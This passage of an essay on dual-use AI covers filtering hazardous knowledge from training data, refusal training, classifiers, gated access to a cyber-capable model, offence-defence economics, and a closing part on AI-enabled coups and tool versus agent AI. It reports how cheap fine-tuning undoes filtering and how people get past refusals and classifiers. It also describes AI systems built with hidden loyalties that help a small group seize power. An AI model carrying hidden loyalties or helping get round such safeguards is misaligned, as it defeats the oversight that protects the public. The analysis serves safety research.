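Anthropic also reports, however, that a month earlier it had described Opus 4.6 as "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". So for a while the useful ability was well ahead of the harmful one, though nobody had planned it. The most likely explanation is that building an exploit takes more of the same skills than a repair does, over a longer series of steps. If so, a slightly weaker model can be good at repairs and poor at attacks, but the next model will be good at both.

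Anthropic was reporting on its own product, so an outside check matters. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

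No one was defending the simulated network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. The model failed to finish a second simulation, of an industrial control system. A month later, ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reported the institute's results for a newer version, which completed the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial system in 3 of 10. The institute has since begun building harder tests with active defences, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

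### Taking the knowledge out

Developers can try to separate useful abilities from harmful ones by changing the training text, modifying the finished model, adding safeguards around it, or screening customers at sign-up. The last column of the table matters because some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers and train it further.

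| Method | What it takes away | Useful ability that goes too | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training text | The knowledge itself | Neighbouring science, more or less of it depending on the filter | Further training can restore the knowledge |
| Training the model to refuse | The answer, though the knowledge stays | Harmless answers on nearby subjects | A little further training undoes it |
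| Classifiers that screen requests and replies | The delivery of the answer | Harmless requests that look dangerous | Anyone can run the model without them |
| Different access for different users | The ability, for everyone outside the chosen group | All the good that outsiders would have done with it | Everyone has the full model |

The most thorough method is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch to know little about biological weapons. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers used another AI model to list the key terms in 24,453 documents on related biology, and treated any training document with two or more of these terms as suspect. The stricter version of the filter removed every suspect document,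 about 8% of the total in the main stage of training. In a gentler version, a small classifier trained partly on examples labelled by experts reviewed the suspect documents in the final stage of training and kept about half of them. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version in which a model could not compare the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but they did about as well as an unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

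The finding of no visible loss applies to subjects outside biology. The researchers designed the filter to remove too much rather than too little, and documents that mention two terms from a list about pathogens must include much about vaccines and ordinary disease. Even the unfiltered model had only a little knowledge of the subject, because the researchers stopped training once it scored 50% on the original test. Removing knowledge from such a model is easier than removing it from a commercial system in 2026.

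A filter that removes whole documents can discard a page of useful biology along with one harmful paragraph. To remove knowledge more precisely, Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered out individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to do anything dangerous, so they used medicine as a stand-in for harmful knowledge and tried to remove it while keeping the rest of biology. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With whole documents removed, the equivalent figure was only about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model answered medical exam questions at roughly the level of chance, but was not noticeably worse at biology or other subjects.

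Larger models did better in every subject, but in medicine the filtered ones fell further behind the unfiltered ones. This is good evidence against the ability reading of the coupling claim, because it shows that models can become more capable in general without keeping pace in one chosen area. But that area was medicine, which most people would want a system to know. The experiment shows that developers can aim a filter accurately, but not that honest scientists have no use for the hazardous part of a science. Virologists, for example, would get no help in their field from a system that lacked knowledge of virology.

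Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found the same pattern in models that learn from protein sequences instead of words. Biologists use such models to predict what a mutation will do, and developers usually publish the weights. The researchers removed all viral proteins from the training data and trained models of five sizes, the largest with 3 billion weights. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved only about 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses (the figure could be anywhere from 13% to 60%), and 99% as much for everything else. Most of the loss was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while some other families hardly changed, so a filter aimed at all viruses worked mainly on one family. It also took away predictions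 that vaccine designers would want.

Filtering is also the safeguard that best resists removal once a model's weights are public, but further training can still undo it cheaply. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues report that earlier safeguards failed within several hundred steps of further training on the forbidden subject, while their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps, on about 300 million tokens. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing that filter would cost less than $100, and they restored the filtered-out abilities of their own largest protein model for about $80.

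Both estimates assume that someone already has suitable data, but getting that data may be the main obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues used documents and test questions that had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce, and those were harmless substitutes for hazardous material. Assembling truly hazardous material would take an expert, who would have less need of the model's help. Nobody has yet measured how much protection this difficulty provides.

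A filtered model can also still use the facts it lacks if someone supplies them. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their models a passage that contained the answer to a question, the models used it well. This is a limited weakness in a model with public weights, because a person who can find the passage can read it too. A company that keeps its weights private could benefit from this ability by storing the hazardous material in a separate database and giving the model access only for trusted users.

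A newer group of methods builds that division into the model. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) trains a model so that what it learns about a subject collects in one part of the network, which the developer can then remove. In a test on a model trained on Wikipedia, this method removed biology with less damage to other subjects than either of two data filters. One filter dropped only the biology articles, and the stricter one also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science, because biology turns up in all of them. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) uses separate modules for virology, cybersecurity and two other dual-use subjects, so that a company could switch on virology for a hospital laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. That model had about 800 million weights, far fewer than commercial systems have, and nobody has shown that subjects stay in their modules in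 models of commercial size.

### Refusals, classifiers and access

Most restrictions that users encounter come from training a finished model to refuse certain requests, which leaves the knowledge in the model. Developers have to decide which requests it should refuse. O'Brien and colleagues note that this usually leaves grey areas, because the same knowledge can be used for good or harm. A model that refuses every request in the grey area will also refuse legitimate requests from biologists.

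*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) trains a model to give hazardous answers only when its reply starts with a special marker, and to refuse otherwise. The company's servers add the marker, and a user who types it into a request gets a refusal. A company could then serve an approved laboratory and the general public from one model, adding the marker only for the laboratory. The hazardous knowledge stays in the weights, though, so the scheme depends on the company keeping the weights private.

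Classifiers are separate programs that read requests and replies and block the ones that look dangerous. They depend on dangerous requests looking different from harmless ones. That is sometimes the case in biology, since few people need detailed help with a dangerous pathogen, but often not in computer security, where a program's owner and a criminal may use the same words to ask for the same flaw. Rathi and Radford note that people keep finding ways past refusals and classifiers, even when a company keeps the model's weights private. The protection is weaker still once the weights are published. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of further training made an open model much more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents.

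When a developer can't tell from a request whether the user wants to repair software or attack it, it can limit access according to who the user is. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview. Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* (2026) reported that the company would let only a select group of technology and cybersecurity companies test the model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* names Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among them, along with more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic gave them $100 million in credits to find and repair flaws in their own code before similar models became widely available. It also gave $4 million to groups that maintain free software. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the model's skill at building attacks was one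 of the main reasons for the restriction. OpenAI has since given different users different access to GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic has done the same with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

Restricting access leaves a system's capability as it was and changes who gets the power. The cost falls on everyone outside the group, including the small hospital and the volunteer programmer, who have flaws to repair like anyone else. It also has a time limit. O'Brien and colleagues put open models six to twelve months behind the best private ones, so a company that restricts its own model delays wide access to the ability by perhaps a year, unless the makers of open models choose to hold it back too. (How much good the delay does depends on whether defenders use it.)

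### From ability to harm

All of these results concern what a system can do in a test. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) studied what people can do with AI systems by running a randomised trial in a biology laboratory. They gave some of their 153 novices AI models from mid-2025 and the others the internet alone. Both groups attempted a series of laboratory tasks like those virologists carry out. Among those with AI help, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

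The trial tests an old reply to worries about AI and weapons, that anyone could find the same information with a search engine. Nielsen accepts this reply for early systems but thinks it no longer holds, because newer models combine scattered sources into something a person can act on. It still seems to have held for the novices in this trial. Written instructions are only part of laboratory work, and a beginner who knows what to do next may still contaminate the sample.

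The result is weaker than it looks because so few people finished. If the groups were about equal in size, about four people finished in one and five in the other. With numbers that small, the trial could easily have come out the same way even if AI help had doubled or halved people's chances of finishing. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but not by enough to rule out luck. The trial also doesn't show how much AI would help trained biologists, who might gain more because they can already do the hands-on work. The models were more than a year old by the autumn of 2026, and no comparable trial with newer ones seems to have appeared, so the best evidence on this question comes from models that few people still use.

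In software, much less stands between the ability and the harm. An exploit requires no manual skill, and the Anthropic engineers who woke up to a finished one were novices too. Even so, an exploit only does damage if someone uses it against a system that is still vulnerable. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of security tests and that GPT-5.5's release led to no catastrophe. That observation covers only the first weeks after the release. It shows that releasing a capable model doesn't automatically lead to disaster, but it can't show that serious harm is unlikely over several years.

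### What separates and what doesn't

Filtering training data works for some things and fails for others. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it worked on biology because the knowledge was precise and came from a small share of the documents. When other researchers filtered out toxic language, their models were sometimes easier to provoke into abuse than unfiltered ones. Being abusive requires no particular facts, so there is nothing specific to remove. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use AI safety methods, similarly distinguishes historical events, which a simple keyword filter can remove, from viewpoints, which take a much more sophisticated one. Filtering is therefore also a dual-use technology, since a government could use it to remove mentions of a massacre it wants people to forget.

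Harmful programming skills are hard to remove without losing useful ones. *Reveal and Release* (2025) describes a model that was made to forget how to write code but kept its skill at mathematics, even though the two draw on overlapping parts of the network. However, the model lost all its useful programming ability along with the harmful. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports a result closer to what developers need. Its model did badly on questions about attacking computers but almost as well as before on questions about computing in general. But the questions about attacks covered known techniques, so answering them was a matter of recall, which filters and similar methods are good at removing.

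No filter could have removed the flaws that Mythos Preview found from its training data, because nobody had known about them. The model found them by reading code and working out what the code would do, which is also how it finds an ordinary bug in a customer's program. Filtering protects laboratory biology better for now, because many of its facts come from experiments, and a system that has never seen the results can't easily work them out by reasoning. That protection weakens as systems get better at reasoning or begin to run experiments themselves. In Wentworth's story, GPT-N could have worked out how to make the bomb from the physics of the generator alone, even if every document about warheads had been deleted.

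## What happens when attackers and defenders get the same multiplier?

If developers can't remove a harmful ability from AI systems without losing a useful one, attackers and defenders will both end up with it. In the simplest case, their gains cancel out. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to break into a country's hospitals, and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. The chance that every attempt fails is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. AI then lets the criminals make 3,000 attempts a year, while the hospitals use it to cut each attempt's chance of success by two-thirds. The chance of at least one break-in is still 63%. If the hospitals only cut each attempt's chance of success by half, the chance of at least one break-in rises to 78%, and if they do nothing, it rises to 95%.

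This calculation assumes that defenders who triple their effort become three times as hard to attack. That depends on what they are defending and how much of it they have already protected.

### Attack first, defence later

The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to prevent or absorb the attack. Military writers have often treated it as a fixed ratio, so that if $3 million of forces can overcome $1 million of defences, $6 million can overcome $2 million. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) showed that the ratio can change as both sides spend more. A wall along half of a border does little good because an army can go round it. Doubling the wall's length closes the border, which much more than doubles the protection. France did not extend the Maginot Line, its chain of border forts, along the frontier with Belgium,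 partly because of the cost, and in 1940 the German army took advantage of the gap.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's similar model of software, a program has *N* flaws. Attackers find *A* of them at random, and defenders find and fix *D*. The average number that attackers can still use is *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*. If there are ten flaws and each side finds one, attackers have 0.9 of a usable flaw on average, because both sides have a one in ten chance of finding the same one. If each side finds five, attackers have 2.5. If each side finds all ten, they have none. Equal growth therefore helps attackers until each side finds half the flaws, and helps defenders after that, a pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

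The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that defenders gain little by looking for flaws, because attackers will mostly find different ones. In the model, this is true only while effort is low. The model also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated and that programmers add no new flaws. If both sides use similar tools and tend to find the same flaws, defenders do better than the formula predicts. If programmers add flaws faster than defenders remove them, defenders may never reach the second half of the curve.

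This pattern appears whenever four conditions are met: a fully defended point withstands attack, defenders can cover every point, attackers can find gaps before they do, and the whole is safe if every point is. Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because if a ship fires enough interceptors to fill the sky, they will collide with one another. Suppose each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping its missile, and every missile that gets through hits. Ten missiles against ten interceptors produce one hit on average, but a hundred against a hundred produce ten, so adding weapons to both sides helps only the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that swarms of armed drones could favour either side, since defending drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn.

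### When equal gains fail to cancel

A society that can survive one attack may not survive ten. In the hospital example, attackers used their multiplier to make more attempts. Suppose they use it to do more damage instead. Suppose also that the country, like the town in the earlier example, can recover from at most five units of damage, and that it recovers fully between attacks.

| | Before AI | After both sides gain threefold |
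|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance that each succeeds | 0.1% | 0.033% |
| Damage from each success | 2 units | 6 units |
| Expected damage a year | 2 units | 2 units |
| Chance of an attack beyond recovery | 0% | 28% |

The expected damage stays the same, but a catastrophe that was impossible now has a 28% chance of happening each year. To bring that chance down to 1%, defenders would have to cut the success rate a hundredfold while attackers gained only threefold. Defenders could also use part of their gain to improve recovery, by keeping spare equipment and backups that hackers can't reach. If that raised the limit from five units to fifteen, the country could survive the larger attacks. So the balance between the two sides depends on where defenders put their effort as well as on how much AI multiplies it.

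### The vulnerable world

The threshold matters most when many people can reach it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far most have been white or grey, meaning beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear explosive out of simple materials, which nobody knew in advance to be impossible.

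His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its present "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what almost everyone condemns, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate. People's motives also vary so much that a few would cause destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. The hypothesis therefore predicts disaster only if technology advances while policing and international cooperation stay roughly as they are.

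Michael Nielsen describes science as a force "democratizing Armageddon". In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) argues that better understanding gives individuals and small groups more power to help and to harm. Anders Behring Breivik killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, which was terrible but no threat to humanity. Nielsen asks how many people a similar attacker could kill with better technology. He worries about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple methods that a small group with ordinary education could follow to do catastrophic damage, though nobody knows of one today.

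Whether a method is a recipe for ruin depends on the conditions in which it is used as well as on the laws of nature. A germ that would devastate one population may do nothing to an immune one, and long-range missiles would be less dangerous in a world that already had a working shield. The worst recipes would be those that no defence could stop. Nielsen expects highly capable AI to speed up the discovery of such recipes, but he doesn't argue for this in detail. He notes that people's intuitions about it seem to follow their training, with physicists and chemists more inclined to believe it than economists. Intuitions that vary by profession are weak evidence, though physicists probably know more than economists about what matter can be made to do.

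Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, improves the question by asking how vulnerable the world is, not just whether it is. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten human survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable share of the world's resources. In 2026, he argues, bioengineering plausibly puts world-changing destruction within reach of smaller groups with far fewer resources. His question is easier to test because it concerns how many people and how much money a given amount of destruction requires. The 2026 laboratory trial with novices, in which AI help made no clear difference, bears on these requirements, though it used models that are now old.

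### How societies supply safety

Nielsen raises a good objection to his own model. Over the past four centuries, science has greatly increased individual power, yet people have become much safer from violence. His explanation is that societies supply safety, some kinds better than others. Companies supply it well when a danger is immediate and visible to customers, as airlines' safety record shows.

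Refrigerators show where this fails. Early models used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to gases called CFCs. These were much safer in a kitchen, but decades later scientists discovered that they damaged the ozone layer. No customer could avoid that harm by buying a different refrigerator, so governments had to agree on a worldwide switch away from CFCs in the Montreal Protocol. It helped that DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, had been looking for substitutes for more than a decade and expected to profit from them.

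Nielsen uses fire as an example of a danger that societies control without controlling its source. By 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, including safer materials and detection, and nobody tries to make matches that can't burn down a house. But codes and inspections take years to set up, whereas anyone can light a match immediately. New defences often depend on institutions like these, which AI may not speed up as much as it speeds up invention. This is a serious problem for the idea of an equal multiplier, because defenders have to wait for institutions that attackers don't need, even when both have the same software.

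Hardly anyone wants a catastrophe, which greatly reduces the number of attackers. But if 100 million people had a recipe for ruin and one in ten million would use it, there would still be ten attackers. Nielsen adds that states may build weapons of total destruction without wanting to use them. The Soviet Union, for example, had a system called Dead Hand to ensure that its missiles would launch even if its leaders were dead. He also points to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. The cult injured thousands of people but never came close to the mass killing it wanted, which suggests that money and intent were not enough in the 1990s. The concern is that AI could supply whatever else such a group would need.

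Defenders also usually have more resources. In the model of software flaws, if defenders find four times as many flaws as attackers, attackers never have more than about 0.6 of a usable flaw, compared with 2.5 when the sides are equal, and defenders finish much sooner. The advantage helps less in missile defence. Two interceptors per missile would let through one missile in a hundred instead of one in ten, but the number of hits would still grow with the size of the attack.

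Some technologies favour defence from the start, though people are bad at telling which. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) recall in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* that most analysts before the First World War failed to see that machine guns and barbed wire had made attack much harder. They think that changes in quantity, such as finding more flaws of a familiar kind, are easier to predict than new forms of attack. Harm also does not always rise steadily as attack gets easier. In the two-state model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, people are best off when defence has a large advantage and worst off in the middle of the range, where states pay for large armies and still fight large wars. When attack is very easy, wars are likely but tend to be smaller and quicker. That result applies to states that can deter each other, so it is little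 reason for reassurance about a lone attacker with nothing to lose.

### Giving defenders a head start

Computer security is the best test so far, because AI companies have tried to give defenders the multiplier first. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for sharing Mythos Preview with selected organisations, began with about 50 of them in April 2026. Anthropic invited about 150 more in June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). (OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak.)

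Finding flaws turned out to be easy. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by late May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, Anthropic reported in October that partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that its own scanning had found about 5,500 more. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that these figures came from only 33 organisations, and that developers had released just over 9,300 patches, or about one for every fourteen flaws.

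Repair has been slowest in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By late May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. In early November its public ledger listed 37,966 findings, of which 217 were marked as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck, a security company, calls this a staggering failure.

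The ledger probably makes the record look worse than it is. VulnCheck itself traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, twice the number marked as fixed, and the larger total seems to include many findings that maintainers hadn't yet received. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a later count of 629 patches for 5,087 flaws in open-source projects, or about one in eight. But reports can waste maintainers' time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, rejected 19 of 34 reports from a newer Anthropic scanner and confirmed six as minor.

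Companies repair their own code much faster than volunteers do, because they can order their programmers to drop everything else and nobody can order volunteers to do that. Anthropic's customers used one of its publicly available models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Birchtree's *AI thinks different* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

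Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find. The table applies the formula to a program with ten flaws and adds a case in which defenders fix only a quarter of those they find.

| Flaws that each side finds | Usable by attackers if defenders fix all they find | Usable by attackers if defenders fix a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
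| 10 | 0 | 7.5 |

When repairs are slow, the danger keeps rising as both sides get better at finding flaws, instead of peaking and then falling. Defenders learn of more problems, but this helps them little because they can't fix them quickly.

AI may also be leading the two sides to the same flaws. Anthropic and Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, both say that separate searchers are now more likely to find the same one, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. This helps defenders who repair quickly, as the model predicts, but attackers may well find other defenders' flaws before they are patched. From January 2027 Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, and Project Zero plans to reach 30 days in 2028. A shorter deadline can hurry a company that has been putting off repairs, but it doesn't give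 volunteer maintainers more time to make them. The researcher Marcus Hutchins warns that maintainers will eventually burn out and give up.

Defenders are also far from finding every bug. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test on 21 known bugs, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Newer models recalled some of the bugs from their training data, but on the nine that no model could recall, the scores still rose from zero to one to five. The tests also found 127 other bugs that apparently nobody had reported. Each new model can therefore find flaws that earlier models could not, so defenders who have fixed everything an older model found will have to start again.

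VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws it traced to Anthropic. Defenders found those flaws first, so the count leaves out flaws that attackers discover with their own models. It also leaves out break-ins that nobody has noticed. In November Google found an exposed server with an attacker's system for finding flaws and weaponizing them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Anthropic had expected other developers to have similar models within six to twelve months, SecurityBrief US reported, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several security tests sooner than that. Defenders had a short head start, and they used most of it to find flaws they hadn't yet fixed.

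### When only a few people have the multiplier

Giving defenders a head start means choosing who counts as a defender. In October Anthropic divided access into three levels. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test of multistage attacks in which the model completed none of 50 attempts for a user without approval, four with first-level approval for defensive work, and 34 with second-level approval for simulated attacks. Anthropic and the US government jointly vet members of the third, least restricted level. This is a sensible way to protect power grids, but it also gives one company and one government control over who gets a powerful tool.

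If AI systems become much more capable, that control could matter far more than any single attack. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize a state. People who try to take power by force have always needed others to cooperate. The coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 collapsed after troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove that need, much as they would remove the need for willing helpers in a plan for mass murder.

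Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI might enable a coup. A head of state could replace people with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into systems that the government or army later adopts. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and design weapons. They recommend clear rules against such uses, audits for hidden loyalties, and sharing access among several institutions so that none has a monopoly. Their argument is about systems more capable than those of 2025, so we can learn from past coups why cooperation matters, but not how likely an AI-enabled coup is.

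Nielsen reaches a similar conclusion by considering a perfectly obedient system, which could do enormous harm if it obeyed Vladimir Putin or Aum Shinrikyo. He therefore cares most about how much power a system gives, whoever is in charge of it. An unequal multiplier is also harder to correct when it lets a group take over a state than when it helps hackers attack hospitals. A hospital can still buy better software after a break-in, but a group that has taken over a state can stop everyone else from getting the means to resist.

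The remedies for the two dangers conflict. Bostrom's remedy for a vulnerable world involves much stronger policing and global governance, possibly including surveillance of everyone, and whoever ran such a system would have the kind of power that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear. Nielsen accepts that surveillance has been important to fire, aviation and nuclear safety, but he wants its limits built into the technology so that people don't have to trust whoever runs it. One example is encryption that lets a company check an order for synthetic DNA against a list of dangerous sequences without reading the rest of the order. He admits that nobody yet knows how to do this for surveillance in general.

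## Is a machine that chooses its own steps still a tool?

Comparing AI to a force multiplier assumes that a person chooses the direction and the machine adds to the effort, as when someone uses AI to plot a coup or break into a hospital's computers. The comparison suits a tool, which acts only as its user directs, step by step, better than it suits an agent, which chooses its own steps towards a goal.

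In 1964 the engineer Robert Fano of MIT compared the computer to a knife in U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* Either can be a weapon in irresponsible hands, he said, and nobody would ban knives for that reason. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has since described AI as a knife that can decide for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder. In a 2023 essay for his firm, a16z, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that AI is code that people build, own and control, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. He argues that animals have motives because they evolved to survive, and that software did not evolve.

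Andreessen is right that software needn't share an animal's drive to survive, but it can choose its own steps without one. A chess program finds winning moves that its programmers never thought of. Harari's knife analogy errs in the other direction by treating the choice of steps as a choice of purpose. A system told to make a salad could decide on every cut without also deciding whether to make a salad or commit murder. The harder problem is how much can go wrong when a person sets the purpose and a machine chooses the steps.

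### The bottle factory

Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician, was one of the first people to take up that problem. He founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people haven't put in, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course. His best evidence was a checkers program that adjusted its own strategy by studying past games. After 10 to 20 hours, it could clearly beat the man who had programmed it.

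Wiener worried mainly about speed. People may be able to understand anything a machine does, he wrote, but perhaps not until long after it has finished. In his example, a factory owner programs his machines for maximum production and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. He could have switched the factory off on any day of those six months, but he didn't know he needed to. Wiener compared this to ataxia, a condition in which a patient with healthy muscles falls over because he can't sense his body's position.

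The factory also did exactly what its owner asked. In "The Monkey's Paw", a story Wiener retells, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after machinery kills his son. Wiener wrote that people who start a machine they can't stop in time had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had lost to his own checkers program, disagreed with Wiener in a reply published in *Science* that September. Samuel had reported that the program could learn to outplay its author in 8 or 10 hours. He had given it the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter, without specifying how much each one mattered or whether it was good or bad. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", he wrote in the reply, in a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur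 L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer laid down.

Samuel's argument holds for the bottle factory, but its owner still goes bankrupt. Samuel showed that a machine's purposes come from people. Wiener's concern was that people can't foresee everything that follows from a purpose, and a subsidiary intention can do a great deal of harm. Samuel's reply is also outdated in one respect, because programmers no longer write the rules. They train a system by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, and they can't tell from those numbers what rules it follows.

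Samuel never came to share Wiener's fears. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962) he called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In draft comments on Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) wrote that the fears had turned out to be "largely unjustified" and that people who shared them were blaming the computer for human failings. Two decades without a disaster are some evidence for his view, but few computers in those years had much choice about what to do next. As Samuel noted, people used them mainly to store and process information.

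Wiener told U.S. News & World Report in 1964 that people could keep machines under control if they used them to extend their own powers, but not if they left everything to the machine. On this view, whether a computer is a tool depends partly on how people use it.

### Advice without action

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the Singularity Institute, a research group that warned about very capable AI and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He suggested that an AI could be intelligent without being an agent. An agent would calculate which action scores best on some measure and then carry it out. A tool would do the same calculation but only show a person the best action, its likely effects and some alternatives. His example was Google Maps, which plans routes better than any driver but leaves the driving to a person.

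Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, replied that showing people the answer is the hard part. A route has only a few consequences that matter to a driver, who knows what they are. A plan to cure a disease could have millions of effects, and a program that summarized them would have to work out which ones its reader would object to. To do that reliably, it would need a good model of human values, which tool AI was supposed to make unnecessary. The user in Wentworth's story, for example, approved the plan for his fusion generator without learning that it could become a bomb.

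The writer Gwern Branwen added an economic argument in 2016. A person who has to approve every step slows a system down, so firms that remove the person will tend to beat firms that don't. Branwen also expected agents to become more capable than tools, because they can choose which examples to learn from and which calculations are worth running. If so, tool AI is safe only as long as everyone accepts a slower and less capable product.

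In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) agrees that businesses want systems that pursue goals, but she doubts that they want the extreme kind. She describes a spectrum that runs from a thermostat, through a thermostat that also works the windows, to a system that keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire. Employers often prefer people who predictably follow rules to people who advance the company in ways nobody foresaw. If the most extreme systems are as hard to handle as their critics fear, buyers have a reason to choose much less extreme ones. Grace imagines a housekeeping robot that runs on a huge number of reflexes such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It would tidy the house reliably without looking for strange new ways to do so. She admits that buyers would still choose more agency than is good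 for society, since some of the harm falls on other people.

Grace also thinks people exaggerate what a firm loses by keeping a person in charge. The right comparison is between an agent and a person with the best available tools. Someone who multiplies quickly in their head will probably do better at buying groceries than someone who has to get out a calculator. For a large financial decision, the calculator is just as good, because a few seconds' delay doesn't matter. So agents may win wherever speed matters, while people with tools do most of the large, one-off work, such as advanced science. One reader objected that if an AI is better than a person, then two AIs will beat a person and an AI. That is probably right about output, but an employer who can't verify a system's aims has reason to accept slower work from people.

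Events since 2022 have gone mostly as Gwern expected. AI companies now sell agents that work for hours without supervision, and the Anthropic engineers who woke up to a finished exploit had let one run overnight. Grace may still be right about where the demand stops, because customers want these agents to follow instructions and complain when they don't.

### A direction of its own

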